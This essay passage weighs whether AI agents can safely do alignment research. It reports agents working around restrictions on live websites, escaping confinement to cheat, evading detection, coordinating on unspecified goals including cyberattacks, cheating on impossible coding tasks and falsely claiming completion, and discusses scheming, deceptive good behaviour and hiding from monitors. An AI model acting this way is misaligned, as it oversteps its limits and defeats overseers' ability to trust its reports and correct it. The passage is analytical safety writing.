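Companies already use general models in jobs limited to research, and the record shows that this can be very productive. The models may still be able to do harm, so safety depends on how they behave, how well the restrictions hold, and whether people can find the mistakes in their work.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows the weakness of restrictions. The company reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

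The problem occurred at more than one company. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in the months before September 2026 in which agents escaped their confinement to cheat on assigned tasks. They also tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. In several of these incidents, the assigned task may have been quite limited. A narrow goal does not limit the means a broadly capable agent might use to reach it.

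Cutting off a model's internet access is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model not to misuse it. Some research may suffer very little without it, as one small comparison in the study of ten alignment failures suggested. Other research needs access to new papers, outside computers or people, and each of these gives a model another way to affect the world.

### Mistakes that people may not notice

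A perfectly contained assistant could still cause a disaster by persuading its operators that a dangerous successor was safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this could happen even if the assistant was not trying to mislead anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to test the next. At each stage, researchers combine the evidence to estimate the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own aims.

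Several parts of this work are hard to supervise, because experts have no clear standard for a good answer and their judgement is wrong in consistent ways. For example, researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI a real opportunity to seize control and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI.

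Combining the results is hard too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe. Suppose each paper would have a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If the papers' errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten relied on an assumption that had a 10% chance of being false, and its failure would make them all wrong, the chance would be at least 10%. These percentages are only illustrative, but agents with the same weights and training could easily share such an assumption without anyone noticing.

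Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training a model on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents also make mistakes that people probably wouldn't. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would give the test away to the model taking it. More obvious failures are still common on hard problems. When developers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

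OpenAI's plan assumed that reviewing alignment research would be much easier than producing it, which people disputed from the start. One participant in the 2022 discussion illustrated the objection with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 proposals would look promising to a human reviewer but only 2^100 of them were correct, a promising proposal chosen at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, so choosing whatever looks best would almost certainly fail.

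Christiano responded to a similar argument by saying that it would apply equally to proposals written by people. He thought that fooling a reviewer was easier than doing good work when the evaluation was short, but that good work soon became easier once evaluations were long and informed critics were looking for faults. His opponents answered that people know something about how their own ideas came about and can judge the process as well as the result. Leike doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal unaided, and hoped that reviewers with help from AI could.

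That question remains open. Bowkis and colleagues think AI help could make the parts of a hard judgement easier to check, but they know of no established method for combining the parts when their errors are related. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, and doubt that the field can tell good plans from bad ones even when people wrote the plans and nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

Making the researcher narrower would not solve this problem, because a specialist trained on flawed human judgements would learn the same flaws as a general model, and its operators would have just as much trouble finding them. A separately trained specialist might still help a company check its general model's work, since the two might make different mistakes. The benefit would be smaller if the specialist had started as a copy of the general model.

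### What present usefulness says about stronger assistants

In its 2022 plan, OpenAI hoped that an AI could be useful for alignment research before it became too dangerous to use, and that its help would be enough to make much more capable successors safe.

The record supports the first hope for the kinds of research agents have done so far. General models have found better training methods, helped to audit other models and sped up engineering without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against the view that no AI could help with alignment until it was already trying to take over.

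The absence of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence about whether these models can be trusted with greater power. If current agents are not capable of causing a catastrophe, none would have happened, whether or not they would cause one given the chance. By Bayes' rule, an outcome that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's opinion. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how the models behave, because in those cases an agent could get around a restriction and did.

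A stronger assistant would have options that weaker ones never had. MIRI's essay warns that some problems may appear only at that stage, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. Tests passed by weaker assistants would then give little assurance about stronger ones. The essay also points out that people normally learn from failed attempts, but might not survive a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI.

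The chain of successors described by Bowkis and colleagues adds to the difficulty. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of correctly judging whether the next one is safe, and the judgements are independent. After ten generations, the chance that every judgement was correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It could be higher if later systems are better judges, or lower if a dangerous system gets through early and helps to assess the rest.

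Gradual progress gives developers some warning. Anthropic found its models' unintended actions and restricted the models' access before much harm had occurred. Monitors have also caught agents cheating. But these warnings depend on models misbehaving in ways people can see, and a more capable assistant may be better at hiding its behaviour as well as at research.
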